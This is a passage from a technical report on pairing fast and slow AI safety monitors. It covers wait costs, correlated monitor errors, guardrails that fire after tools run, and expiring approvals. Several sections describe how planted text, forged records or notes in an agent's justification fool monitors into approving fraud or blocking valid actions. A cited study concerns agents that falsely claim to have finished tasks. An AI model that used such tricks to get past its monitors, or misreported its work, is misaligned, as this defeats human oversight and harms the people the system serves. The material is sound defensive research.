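The wait for a slower model varies widely between systems. In one robot system, Zhang measured 52 milliseconds for a call to the slower model and 55 for a fast action. In another, which calls a language model over the internet, published figures imply 36 to 52 seconds for a call to the slower model and 40 milliseconds for a fast step. Longer answers also take more time. A local model took 0.46 seconds to name the next subgoal in one sentence and 2.15 seconds when it described the scene before giving a plan.

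A fixed schedule can also be optimal. Suppose that failures begin at random in a share π of steps and last until the next call. If the robot calls every k steps, a failure lasts k/2 steps on average. With c as the cost of a call and w as the cost of one step of failure, the average cost per step is

c/k + wπk/2,

which is lowest at k = √(2c/(wπ)). If a call costs half as much as a step of failure and failures begin in 1% of steps, the robot should call every 10 steps. An adaptive rule can do better only if failures are more likely in some states than in others and the robot's estimates reflect the difference.

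Zhang's simulation supports this. With calls on about a quarter of the steps, the adaptive rule had a success rate of 0.825 and the fixed schedule 0.762. When Zhang made failures equally likely at every step, the difference shrank to 0.005. The simulated slow model always corrected the failure, so the simulation tests only the timing of calls.

The fast model's own confidence is the obvious source for the probability. Bailo tested this on the 600 Doom questions, counting an answer as correct if it matched that of a rule-based program. A small model called Laya got 56% right. When the reasoning model Qwen3.6 answered the 30% of questions on which Laya was least confident, the share rose to 75%, which was 15 points more than when Qwen3.6 answered a random 30%. Bailo had used these same questions to pick both the model and the 30%. When he picked them on half of the games and measured on the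 other half, the gain was 13 points, or 8 if the fast models received the answer options in random order.

The most accurate fast models, Kev 9B and Strands Decider, got 60% and 59% right, but their confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and they gained nothing over random selection. Even Laya's confidence was useful only for telling kinds of situation apart. It was low in the kinds that Laya handled badly, such as heading for the exit, but within one kind of situation it did no better than chance. The confidence of a monitor like this might be lower in fog, where it performs poorly, but would not show in which foggy scene it had missed a pedestrian.

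A well-timed call is also worth little if the slow model's answer is bad. In live play, Bailo's system called the reasoner after three unconfident decisions in a row or when the game showed signs of stalling, such as repeated failed commands or no new ground in 15 seconds. The player did not reach the exit in any of the 33 games. When Bailo replaced the reasoner with a fixed instruction to explore, the player covered as much ground but died more often (2.7 times per game against 1.3, with only three games each). The reasoner often misread the situation. In the main variants, a closed door blocked its plan 25 times, and in 17 of those cases it concluded that the door needed a key, although the doors on that route were ordinary.

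Zhang found a similar problem with a simulated robot arm. The slow model rewrote the fast model's instructions, either every 25 steps or when the arm stalled. The stall trigger was better targeted, with 55% of its calls on the three tasks where the robot succeeded least, compared with 38% for the schedule. Even so, the robot succeeded in 43 of 90 attempts with the stall trigger and 39 with the schedule, compared with 52 for the fast model alone, though those differences could be noise. On a second set of tasks, scheduled rewrites cut the successes from 48 in 100 to 6, a drop too large to be noise. A version that undid a rewrite if the arm stalled again succeeded 48 times.

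Waiting for the slower model's verdict is worthwhile only if that model is better than the fast monitor at the kind of case being judged. Designers should test this separately for each kind of case, since waiting can improve results on average but make them worse for some kinds.

### One model that monitors and reasons at once

Part of the delay comes from starting the slow reasoner only after the alarm. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur et al., 2026) describes AsyncLLM, a framework in which one language model runs several processes at once. In the monitoring version, a quick probe checks each new piece of input, and a background process reasons about the pieces the probe selects. Another probe checks whether the reasoning has found anything to report, and a writer process then produces the answer. The processes share memory, so each can use what the others have produced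 so far without reading it again as text.

Yakushev and colleagues tested this on 34 tasks in which the model reads the logs of a running program and has to identify a problem such as a memory leak. These are the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

| Agent | Correct | Forward passes | Share of the log seen before answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential, answers at the end | 61.8% | 8,452 | 100% |
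| Sequential, may answer early | 47.1% | 6,641 | 59% |
| Sequential, may skip parts of the log | 26.5% | 3,686 | 66% |
| AsyncLLM | 55.9% | 3,837 | 55% |

The best sequential agent solved 21 tasks and AsyncLLM solved 19, a difference that could easily be chance. AsyncLLM needed less than half as many forward passes (runs of the model's network). But one pass can produce a token for several processes at once, and about two were active on average, so AsyncLLM mainly saved time rather than reducing the amount of text the model generated.

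The value of an earlier answer depends on how the harm builds up. If it accumulates evenly over the log and stops at a correct answer, the agent that answers at the end prevents none of it, while AsyncLLM prevents about a quarter (0.56 × 0.45), assuming its correct answers come as early as its wrong ones. If the harm begins only after the log ends, the slower agent's two extra solved tasks matter more. The accuracy figures don't separate misses from false alarms, so they don't show how many needless holds AsyncLLM would cause.

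A model that reasons in the background can still fall behind. Without instructions from Yakushev and colleagues to ignore unrelated problems and limit its reasoning, Qwen3.6 couldn't keep up with the incoming logs, and its accuracy dropped below 10%. They also warn that an agent built this way may take a harmful action before its slower reasoning or monitoring can intervene. Concurrent reasoning shortens the wait for the slow verdict, but the system still needs a rule for what to do in the meantime.

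### When the estimate is wrong

The main objection to the cost-of-waiting rule is that its estimates may be least accurate when they matter most. Until 1.2 seconds before the impact in Tempe, Uber's software predicted either that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path or that the car could steer around her. A car following an expected-loss rule based on these predictions would have kept driving too. An attacker can also mislead a software agent by planting text that describes a live database as a disposable test copy, which lowers the estimated harm of deleting it.

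Estimates can also look more accurate in hindsight than they would be during a run. Zhang analysed 929 recorded robot runs to see whether the pattern of slow calls predicted failure. The predictor reached an AUC of 0.93 (0.5 is chance) when it used statistics from the whole run, but only 0.62 when it used the first few decisions, which are all a robot would have early on.

Defenders of the rule can reply that fixed rules depend on the same estimates without stating them. Anyone who applies the OR rule in the invented example has assumed that a hazard always does at least 55 times as much harm as a needless stop. Uber's one-second suppression implied that a second without braking would do less harm than the false alarms it prevented, at any speed, given an attentive operator. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB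 concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention. Zhang states mathematically the general point that a fixed schedule is optimal only if the value of a call never changes.

The rule can also tolerate moderate errors over many similar decisions. In Zhang's formula for the best schedule, misjudging the cost of a call by a factor of two raises the part of the total that depends on the schedule by only about 6%, while a factor of ten raises it by 74%. When Zhang simulated the adaptive rule with some of the estimates replaced by random numbers, its advantage over a fixed schedule barely changed with up to 30% replaced and disappeared at around 80%.

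This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Zhang spread the errors at random over all steps. In Tempe the errors were about the one object that mattered. A low average cost over thousands of harmless decisions doesn't make the estimate safe to rely on if it fails whenever there is a real hazard.

Zhang also describes a break-even rule that needs no probabilities. The system waits until the accumulated loss from not calling equals the cost of a call, and then calls. Its total cost is at most twice that of a planner who knew in advance how long the problem would last. If the problem ends before the system calls, its cost is no more than the planner's. If the problem continues, the system incurs the cost of a call twice, once in losses and once for the call itself. The rule would work well for a slow memory leak but can't help with a collision, which does all its harm at once.

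The reply shows that designers can't avoid estimating costs, but they can make the estimates before the system runs. They can sort actions into a few classes, such as those a user can undo, those nobody can undo and those that could injure someone, and set a priority rule for each. Claude Code's auto mode does something similar by exempting edits inside the project directory. The running system then only has to identify the class, and it can use the strictest rule when the class is unclear. That rule will waste some time on harmless actions, but engineers can check the estimates in advance, and planted text or a misread sensor can do damage only by making the system choose the wrong class.

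## Whether the two monitors make the same mistakes

All four rules combine two verdicts, and how much the second verdict adds depends on how often both monitors are wrong about the same case. In the invented example, the OR rule misses only 5 hazards in 1,000 because the calculation assumes independent errors. Arguments for layered safeguards often depend on the same assumption. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes safety techniques that each fail once in 100 cases. Combining enough of them reduces the risk to one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but leaves it at one in 100 if they all fail on the same cases.

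### The general formula

Write m₁ and m₂ for the two miss rates, 0.10 and 0.05 in the example. For any two monitors that judge the same cases,

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + c,

where c is the covariance of their misses. It is positive if the monitors tend to miss the same hazards, zero if their misses are independent, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, express it through the correlation ρ:

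c = ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)).

The square root is about 0.065 here, so a correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 0.5% to about 1.2%. The joint rate can't exceed the better monitor's own miss rate, so it must lie between 0% and 5%. The same reasoning gives the limits for false alarms. Per million actions, the results are:

| | No shared errors | Independent errors | Maximum overlap |
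| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazards missed, OR rule | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Hazards missed, confirmation rule | 150 | 145 | 100 |
| Needless stops, OR rule | 59,940 | 59,440 | 49,950 |
| Needless stops, confirmation rule | 0 | 500 | 9,990 |

When the monitors' misses overlap as much as possible, the OR rule catches no more hazards than the slow reasoner alone, and the fast monitor helps only by stopping 900 of them sooner. Overlapping false alarms help the OR rule, because two alarms about the same harmless action cause only one stop, but they hurt the confirmation rule, which relies on the slow reasoner to reject the fast monitor's false alarms. Under the hold rule, which ends with the same errors, the overlap in misses also determines how many hazards the system pauses and then wrongly releases, from none at maximum overlap to 50 if the monitors share no misses.

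### What produces shared errors

Two monitors built on the same base model are likely to miss the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if they have the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. In one set of tests, two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so upgrading both monitors may reduce the misses they have in common by less than their separate miss rates suggest. Claude Code's auto mode runs this risk because it uses one model for both stages.

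Shared training data can have a similar effect even if the models differ, since both are unfamiliar with any kind of hazard missing from the data. A shared input causes shared mistakes more directly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent and its judge that agree because both rely on the same outdated source. A forged record that both monitors read can likewise mislead them both, however different they are.

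Monitors that share none of these things can still fail together if some hazards are simply harder to detect. Suppose a tenth of the hazards occur in fog. The fast monitor misses 55% of those and 5% of the rest, and the slow reasoner misses 32% and 2%. Their overall miss rates are still 10% and 5%, and their errors are independent both in fog and in clear weather. But the joint miss rate is

0.1 × 0.55 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0185,

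nearly four times the 0.5% that the overall rates would predict.

### Measurements on real pairs

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested monitors for software agents on the same 560 actions that should have been blocked. One monitor was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. In the table, a request for human review counts as a catch.

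| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The second judge missed about half of the actions that the first one missed. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. A fixed-rule layer with a judge is also closer to the fast and slow pairs in this report, so the first row favors the OR rule. But it doesn't establish that the rules and the judge miss actions independently. All the rule-and-judge pairs failed the independence test that Yang had specified in advance, mostly because there were too few joint misses to decide. On another team's set of risky shell scripts, where every monitor missed most cases, the misses of such pairs were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

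Independent errors alone also don't make a monitor useful. On actions involving cloud services and similar systems, the rules missed 53% of what they should have blocked. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rules' overall miss rate by about a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed, so the combined system was no better than before.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. It includes a pair of monitors with a larger difference in speed, a small statistical detector that takes 1.19 milliseconds and a language-model judge that takes about 4 seconds. Their scores have a correlation of 0.41, and each catches some false claims that the other misses. The 0.41 can't be used as ρ in the formula because it describes the scores on all cases, while ρ describes only misses on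 hazardous ones.

Monitors that check for different things seem to work best together. In tests on camera-based aircraft landing, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found that combining different types of monitor improved safety by nearly the sum of their separate gains, although the system was also available less often. Agia and colleagues' Sentinel, whose monitors read different data, came close to the result expected if their errors were independent.

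### Which monitors an attacker can fool together

A correlation between the monitors' errors describes the average case, but an attacker can look for the cases where both fail. Zanolini (2026) therefore asks which sets of monitors a single attack can fool, in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*.

In his example, an AI agent proposes to pay a supplier's invoice, and three strong models check the payment by reading the same e-mail. An attacker who replaces the bank account in that e-mail fools all three, so they protect no better than one monitor would. If three cheaper models instead each read a different source (the invoice, the company's own vendor record or the supplier's web portal), a forged invoice fools only the model that reads it. But the agent also attaches a written justification, which every monitor reads. An attacker who plants a note there, such as a fake warning that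 the supplier is under investigation, can make several monitors refuse a correct payment, whatever record they check.

Zanolini's model therefore uses two lists. Each set A on the first contains monitors that one attack can fool into approving a bad action, which in this report's terms is a miss. Each set R on the second contains monitors that one attack can fool into blocking a good action, a false alarm. He calls a rule safe if it lets no bad action through, and live if it lets all the good ones through. With M as the set of all monitors, a rule that is both safe and live exists only if

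A ∪ R ≠ M for every A and every R.

To see why, suppose some A and R together include every monitor. In one case the action is bad, and the attack fools the monitors in A that are not in R, so they approve while the rest correctly object. In the other case the action is good, and the attack fools everyone in R, so they object while the rest correctly approve. The same monitors approve in both cases, so no rule based on the verdicts can block the bad action and execute the good one, even if it waits longer.

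If the condition holds, a simple rule works: execute the action unless all the monitors that approve it belong to a single set A. The condition comes from distributed computing, where engineers have long studied which computers in a network may fail together. Zanolini applies it to monitors and estimates the two lists from attacks.

### The experiments with twelve and thirteen monitors

The twelve monitors came from pairing each of four small open models with each of the three records. A pilot suggested that the two lists were very different, and Zanolini then tested this on new payments and attacks, with hypotheses fixed in advance. He counted a monitor as fooled by an attack if it gave the wrong verdict on at least half of the payments.

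The monitors fooled into approving fraud fell into three groups, each made up of exactly the monitors that read the same record. This is partly by design, because a forged record can fool only the monitors that read it. A persuasive justification could have fooled monitors across all three groups, but none did so reliably. In the main study, no justification made its target monitor approve more than 8.3% of the frauds used to develop that justification.

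Blocking correct payments was much easier. The largest sets of monitors fooled into refusing them contained 8 to 10 of the 12 and included readers of every record. All 38 blocking notes aimed at particular models worked on Ministral, whatever their target, and none worked on Gemma. When Zanolini hid the justification from the monitors, the notes had almost no effect.

He compared rules on attacks he had not used to tune them. The simplest rule for these lists is to pay if the approving monitors have read at least two different records.

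| Rule | Frauds paid | Correct payments blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval from readers of two records | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Best weighted vote | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Majority | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Every monitor must approve | 0.0% | 99.3% |

The last row is the OR rule, since any objection stops the payment. Most of the correct payments in the test were under attack, so the 99.3% doesn't apply to ordinary use. But it does show how easily an attacker can disable a system when any one of twelve monitors can stop a payment and the monitors are easy to fool.

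The main hypothesis about the worst case failed. One note, written to fool Gemma, led ten of the twelve monitors to block correct payments. The two that still approved them read the invoice, and a forged invoice could make both approve a fraud. This violated the condition, and no rule for the twelve monitors could be both safe and live against every attack in the study. Zanolini reports this as a negative result, as he had committed to do.

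In a second comparison, also planned in advance, he added a thirteenth monitor, a program that compares the payment with the vendor record. A note can't change its verdict, but a forged vendor record can. Under the note that had made the condition fail for the twelve-monitor pool, the monitors that still approved now read two records, and the condition held again. The two-record rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, and the best vote blocked 5.8%.

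Better models solved only part of the problem. In additional tests with no hypotheses fixed in advance, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored all the planted notes written for the small models, and Gemini 4 Argon obeyed one. But a forged record fooled every model that read it. The payments were synthetic, and Zanolini had adjusted the prompt using cases without attacks, which he thinks may have helped the small models resist approving fraud.

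### What this implies for two monitors

If all that matters is how many monitors an attack can fool, the condition for n monitors becomes

n ≥ a + r + 2b + 1.

A system with two monitors can tolerate an attack that fools one of them, whichever it is, but only if the attack works in one direction. If attackers can only make one monitor wrongly approve, the system should require both approvals, which is the OR rule. If they can only make one monitor wrongly object, a single approval should be enough, which is the confirmation rule. If they can do either, neither rule works, because a "safe" from the fast monitor and an "unsafe" from the slow reasoner could mean a hazard that fooled the first or a harmless action that fooled the second. The exception is when the designer knows that one particular monitor can't be fooled, in which case the system can follow that one.

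No priority rule for two monitors can guarantee both safety and liveness if an attacker can fool either one in either direction. But the guarantee covers only the worst case, so one rule can still do much less harm on average than another.

The advantage of counting records also disappears with two monitors. If they read different records, requiring approval from two records is the same as the OR rule, and one gullible monitor can block everything. If they read the same record, the system never approves anything. The experiments also don't cover pre-emption, because the payment waits for the verdicts. The advice that still applies is to give the monitors different evidence and make at least one of them impossible to persuade.

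### Counting joint errors

A designer can find out how often two monitors make the same mistakes by running both on the same labelled cases and counting each combination of verdicts, separately for hazards and harmless cases. These counts show how many errors each rule for combining the verdicts would make. The designer can't get them from the monitors' separate error rates. Logs from a system that sends only flagged cases to the slow reasoner aren't enough either, because they lack its verdicts on the other cases.

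A hundred hazards are enough to tell the extremes apart in the running example, since maximum overlap would produce about 5 joint misses and independence usually none or one. Precise estimates take far more hazards. Even with Yang's 560 actions, the 7 joint misses are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The designer also has to decide beforehand how to count verdicts that are neither safe nor unsafe. One of the judges asked for human review so often that its miss rate was 1.4% if those requests counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't.

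Testers need to count the errors two monitors share under attack separately from those they share on ordinary inputs. In Zanolini's main study, shared errors on ordinary payments didn't predict which monitors would fail together under attack. Testers also need to give both monitors the same attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that if a tester tailors a separate prompt to each safeguard and both prompts succeed, this doesn't show that any single prompt would get past both safeguards.

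## Verdicts that arrive too late

A correct verdict can be useless if it arrives too late, but counts of joint errors only record whether each verdict was right or wrong. A late alarm reports a real hazard after the harm is done. For example, the slow reasoner returns "unsafe" at 10 seconds, but the agent deleted the database at 2 seconds. An expired approval is a "safe" verdict that is no longer true when the system acts on it. For example, the slow reasoner correctly judges that a lane was free at 0 seconds, but another car moves in before the system acts on its answer.

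Delaying an action until the verdict arrives prevents alarms from coming after the harm, but it makes expired approvals more common. By the time the action starts, the information used to approve it has aged by at least the time the check took.

### Guardrails that race with the agent

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a software library for building agents that call tools. Its input guardrails check the user's request, often with a small model, and halt the agent if they find a problem. By default, a guardrail starts at the same time as the agent. The library's *Guardrails* documentation warns that the agent may therefore have run tools before the guardrail triggers.

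An alarm prevents all harm only if the guardrail stops the agent before its first tool call takes effect. If the agent produces that call 3 seconds after the request, a classifier that takes one second is fast enough, but a reasoning model that takes 10 seconds is not. A late alarm can still stop the calls that follow.

A user, rach (2025), asked OpenAI about making the agent wait for the guardrail. A maintainer closed the request on 1 April 2025, pointing out that developers could run the guardrail first in their own code. When rach asked why the agent doesn't wait by default, the maintainer said this reduces latency, because the agent has already made progress if the guardrail finds nothing.

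That is a sensible reason when hazards are rare. If a guardrail takes 2 seconds and one request in 1,000 is hazardous, making every request wait adds about 33 minutes of total waiting per hazardous request. That delay would not be worthwhile for the guardrail in OpenAI's own example, which looks for maths homework, but it would be for an agent that can delete customer records.

In *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, another user, adeelmc, reported a worse problem in version 0.1.0. The guardrail raised its error on time, but the agent's tools still ran afterwards. A designer who measures only how fast a monitor returns a verdict will therefore underestimate G, which also includes the time needed to cancel work in progress. Some work can't be cancelled at all, such as a payment request that has already reached a bank.

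Version 0.6.0, released later in 2025, added a setting that makes an input guardrail finish before the agent starts. Parallel execution is still the default.

Even a blocking input guardrail leaves gaps. It examines only the user's request, so it can't detect instructions the agent later picks up from a web page. Output guardrails examine the final answer, and the Python version of the documentation, also titled *Guardrails*, specifies that they always run after the agent completes, so any tool calls have already run. Tool guardrails do run before each call, but only for functions the developer has defined, not for the built-in tools that run shell commands and patch files.

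For actions like these, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends approvals, which pause the run until a person or a policy decides. The guide also advises developers to put checks next to the tool that creates the side effect. For cybersecurity work, it recommends blocking the action if the reviewer doesn't answer in time.

### Letting the model compute but not act

Running the check in parallel does harm only when a tool changes something. A design between the two modes starts the agent and the guardrail together, lets the model compute, and holds its first tool call until the verdict is in. The extra wait is then

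max(0, G − A),

because the check uses time that the model needs anyway. The table assumes that the model takes 3 seconds to produce its first tool call.

| Design | First tool call with a 2-second check | First tool call with a 10-second check | Can a tool run before the verdict? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel | after 3 s | after 3 s | yes, if the check is slower than the model |
| Blocking | after 5 s | after 13 s | no |
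| Held effects | after 3 s | after 10 s | no |

With a fast check, this design is as safe as blocking and as quick as running in parallel. It wastes some computation whenever the guardrail blocks a request, which OpenAI gives as one reason to prefer a blocking check. A developer could build it with tool guardrails that wait for the input guardrail's verdict, though the same gap for built-in tools would remain.

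Holding back effects can also work beyond the first call, if the agent continues in a private copy of its environment. *TomasuLLM* (2026) uses this method to make agents faster. The system runs likely tool calls ahead of time, and their results become visible only when it commits them. Before a commit, it checks four things without running the tool again:

- The tool performed the action that the main agent now wants.
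- The data it read is still current.
- Its output has the expected standard form.
- Its pending changes still apply.

These checks establish that running the call early gave the same result as running it now would, but not that the call is safe. A designer could add the slow reasoner's approval as a fifth condition. The checks also assume that a tool's behaviour depends only on the data the system recorded it reading, so a tool that reads an unrecorded source could pass them with an outdated result.

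*Cordon* (2026) proposes a similar boundary around a whole task. It sorts existing safeguards by when they act, from defences that apply before planning to recovery and audit after the damage. Early safeguards can block an effect but have little evidence of what the agent is doing, while later ones have more evidence but may act too late to prevent anything. Holding a task's effects until the end lets a slow reasoner review the whole task while the effects can still be blocked. For instance, it could detect that an agent has read a private file and then prepared an e-mail to a stranger, while the e-mail is still unsent.

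A system that can't hold back every action can still hold back the irreversible ones. *SPECMEM* (2026) tested this on simulated streams of 400 tool calls. The system guessed each next call by repeating the user's last call to the same tool, and the guess was wrong whenever the user now meant a different object. Running only high-confidence guesses reduced the number of wrong irreversible calls but didn't eliminate them. A gate that refused to run irreversible tools early did eliminate them. It still allowed about 214 harmless early runs per stream, but about 41 correct irreversible calls had to wait for confirmation. *SPECMEM* acknowledges that the gate prevents these errors by design. This depends on correct labels, because the gate lets a destructive tool through if a developer has marked it as harmless.

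Some effects can't be held back without stopping the agent. If the agent needs a booking number from an airline's server, it has to make the booking to get one. Even the terms of a web search may disclose something private. A robot can't move its arm provisionally, so a physical system needs a guarantee about timing instead, such as AESOP's limit on how many steps the language model may take.

### Text that a reader has already seen

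Chat products face a milder version of the late alarm when they stream text. A check on a complete answer can't begin until the model has finished writing, but users don't like waiting at an empty screen. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that, over 20 requests to GPT-4o, the first token appeared after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it.

Suppliers have chosen different defaults. By default, OpenAI's separate Guardrails library finishes every check before the user receives any text, according to the company's *Streaming vs Blocking*. Developers who turn on streaming accept the same risk as with AWS's asynchronous mode. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails checks streamed output in chunks of 200 tokens. By default, it sends each chunk to the user before checking it, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*. If the check fails, the stream ends with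 an error message, but the user already has the chunk.

How much a late verdict matters depends on who receives the text. People read roughly four words a second, so if the check takes one second and the app then deletes the 200-token chunk, a person will have read only a few words of it. If the app leaves the chunk on the screen, the alarm only keeps the reader from seeing the text that would have followed. A program that receives the same stream gets all 200 tokens at once and may act on them before the verdict arrives.

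NVIDIA's other setting checks each chunk before sending it. The system collects 200 tokens before sending anything under either setting, so checking first adds only the time the check takes. This looks like the better choice for most products, unless a slow reasoning model does the check.

Checking text in chunks doesn't remove the problem completely, because the next chunk can make an earlier one objectionable even if approving it was reasonable at the time. The first half of a recipe for a poison may look like ordinary cooking. NVIDIA passes the last 50 tokens of each chunk to the next check for context, so the monitor may recognise the recipe in the second chunk, but by then the user already has the first.

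### Measuring how often approvals expire

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often this happens in systems that adjust themselves while running. A controller observes the system's current state and proposes an action, such as raising a sensor's transmission power. A language model approves or rejects the proposal, and the system carries out approved actions. The state keeps changing throughout this process, even without an attacker.

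They measured an approval's age in control steps, counted from the observation it is based on. If Δ is the time from the observation to the action and T the time between control steps, the age is

K = Δ / T, rounded up.

A delay of 2 seconds in a system with a step every 0.25 seconds gives K = 8.

Shraga and colleagues replayed recorded runs. For each proposed action, a fixed program called the reference checker determined whether the action was admissible in the state at the time of the check. They then ran the checker on the same action in the state K steps later in the recording. Because the same program gave both verdicts, any difference between them came from the change in the system.

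The study used five simulators. DeltaIoT simulates a network of wireless sensors that adjusts its communication settings. An action there is admissible as long as packet loss is at most 0.10. SimTune tunes a model of cloud and edge computing, and mRubis repairs the software of an online marketplace. Switch changes between object-detection models as the load varies, and SimDex assigns jobs to servers.

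The share of actions whose verdict had changed after eight steps ranged from 5.3% in SimDex to 48.4% in DeltaIoT. In DeltaIoT, the old verdict therefore matched the new one hardly more often than a coin toss would. The share there and in SimTune was already near 48% after one step, so a faster monitor would gain almost nothing unless it could answer within the same step. Speed would help more in mRubis, where the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. The length of a step varies between simulators, so they can't be compared in seconds.

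These rates include changes in both directions. An inadmissible action that becomes admissible is only a missed opportunity. To measure the dangerous change, from admissible to inadmissible, Shraga and colleagues ran each simulator with the reference checker's approvals and found that between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer valid eight steps later. Even a monitor that made no mistakes at the time of the check would therefore have authorised an inadmissible action up to a quarter of the time.

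They also replayed approvals from four language-model judges: Claude Haiku, GPT-4o mini, and small versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. In DeltaIoT, between 11.5% and 36.8% of each judge's approvals were invalid after eight steps. These rates mix approvals that expired with approvals that were wrong from the start, so they don't show which judge is better or how much of the problem is due to delay. The judge with the lowest rate may have approved fewer borderline actions. The reference checker's approvals expired 24% of the time in the same simulator, though in different runs. Stronger models would make fewer mistakes at the time of the check, but their approvals could still expire afterwards.

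All these figures come from replaying recorded runs, so they don't reflect how a real delay would have changed what happened next. The reference checker also tests only one number against a limit, so an action that passes can still be unsafe for other reasons.

### The validity horizon

An approval is likely to last longer if the system is far from its limit and changing slowly. Shraga and colleagues combine the two in a gate called the Freshness-Bounded Shield. It estimates a validity horizon, the number of steps for which an approval should hold:

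validity horizon = distance to the limit / recent change per step.

Suppose the limit for packet loss is 0.10, the current reading is 0.06, and the reading has lately been changing by 0.01 per step. The distance is 0.04, so the approval lasts

0.04 / 0.01 = 4 steps.

If the action will take place three steps after the observation, it goes ahead. If the verdict takes eight steps, the system uses its fallback instead. The horizon is zero when the reading is at or beyond the limit. The shield also caps the horizon and sets a minimum rate of change, because otherwise a reading that briefly stayed constant would produce an approval that never expired.

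The recent change is a moving average that gives the newest step a weight of 0.1:

new average = 0.1 × latest change + 0.9 × old average.

Averaging smooths out noise but reacts slowly to a sudden jump. Suppose the average change per step is 0.01 and packet loss jumps from 0.02 to 0.07, which is 0.03 below the limit. The average rises only to 0.014, so the estimated horizon is 0.03 / 0.014, or two full steps. A second jump of the same size would cross the limit in one step.

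The horizon would be a guarantee if the designer knew the largest possible change per step and divided by that. With a maximum of 0.05 in this case, the approval would not last one step. The shield drops the guarantee so that approvals last long enough to use, which is why Shraga and colleagues call it a heuristic.

The next table shows the share of approvals that had expired after eight steps and includes versions of the shield that use only half of the formula.

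| Simulator | No shield | Distance only | Recent change only | Full shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeltaIoT | 24.0% | 0.0% | 23.9% | 0.0% |
| SimTune | 24.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| mRubis | 13.8% | 0.0% | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| Switch | 6.8% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SimDex | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The full shield reduced expired approvals from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%. Nearly all of the reduction came from using the distance to the limit, and the version that used only distance did even better. But a gate can prevent expired approvals by rejecting almost everything, so evaluating the shield also requires measuring how well the system still does its job.

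Shraga and colleagues tested this only in the DeltaIoT simulator. The average reward per run was −960 both without a shield and with the full one. It fell to −1,050 with distance alone and to −1,200 with a fixed deadline, which rejects every approval beyond a certain age. Every approval in this test was eight steps old, so a fixed deadline could only accept all of them or none. It presumably accepted none, so −1,200 would be the reward for always using the fallback. The full shield therefore appears to have rejected the right approvals, at least in this simulator.

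The rewards may also be equal because exceeding the packet-loss limit has little effect on them, which would mean the shield added little by that measure. Without the shield, 24% of the approvals had expired, yet the reward was no lower. An expired approval is a risk, but how much harm it does depends on what the limit protects.

The shield hasn't been combined with a language model's approvals. The experiment used the reference checker's approvals instead. The shield also needs a number with a known limit, such as packet loss or the distance to an obstacle. It can't be used to stop a software agent from deleting the wrong branch, because nobody can compute how close the agent is to doing so.

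### Rules for using an old verdict

Shraga and colleagues propose that every approval should include the state and action it covers, the time of the observation, a rule for when the approval expires or needs rechecking, and a fallback. They call this a freshness contract, and each part of it matters for a system with two monitors.

The time has to be that of the observation, not of the verdict's arrival. In this continuation of the invented example, the fast monitor keeps running while the slow reasoner works:

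| Verdict arrives | Monitor | Verdict | Time of the observation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 s | fast | unsafe | 0 s |
| 6.1 s | fast | unsafe | 6 s |
| 10 s | slow | safe | 0 s |

Software that acts on whichever signal arrived last resumes the action at 10 seconds, although the alarm at 6.1 seconds is based on evidence that the slow reasoner never received. Under a safer rule, a verdict of "safe" about time s can cancel only alarms about time s or earlier. The slow verdict then cancels the first alarm, but the second stays in effect.

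This rule works poorly if the fast monitor raises many false alarms. At ten checks a second and a false positive rate of 5%, the chance of no new false alarm during the slow reasoner's ten seconds is about 0.6% if errors are independent, so the system would almost never resume. For the system to resume on time in 90% of harmless cases, the fast monitor could raise a false alarm in only about one check in 1,000.

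An approval also has to cover one exact action, including its arguments. In the SPECMEM experiment, the wrong guesses used the right tool on the wrong object, so an approval that covered only the tool's name would have allowed them. OpenAI likewise recommends giving the reviewer the exact proposed action. Each approval should work only once, because an agent may repeat a command when the reply to the first attempt is lost, and a second payment or deletion is a new action.

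Long delays make rechecking, the last part of the contract, more important. OpenAI's library lets developers store a paused run and resume it once a reviewer has decided. Suppose someone approves cancelling an order on Monday, and the application resumes the run on Thursday, after the order has shipped. The approval covers this action and hasn't been used, but cancelling the order is no longer right. The library's four-step approval procedure doesn't check whether the facts have changed, so the developer has to add that check.

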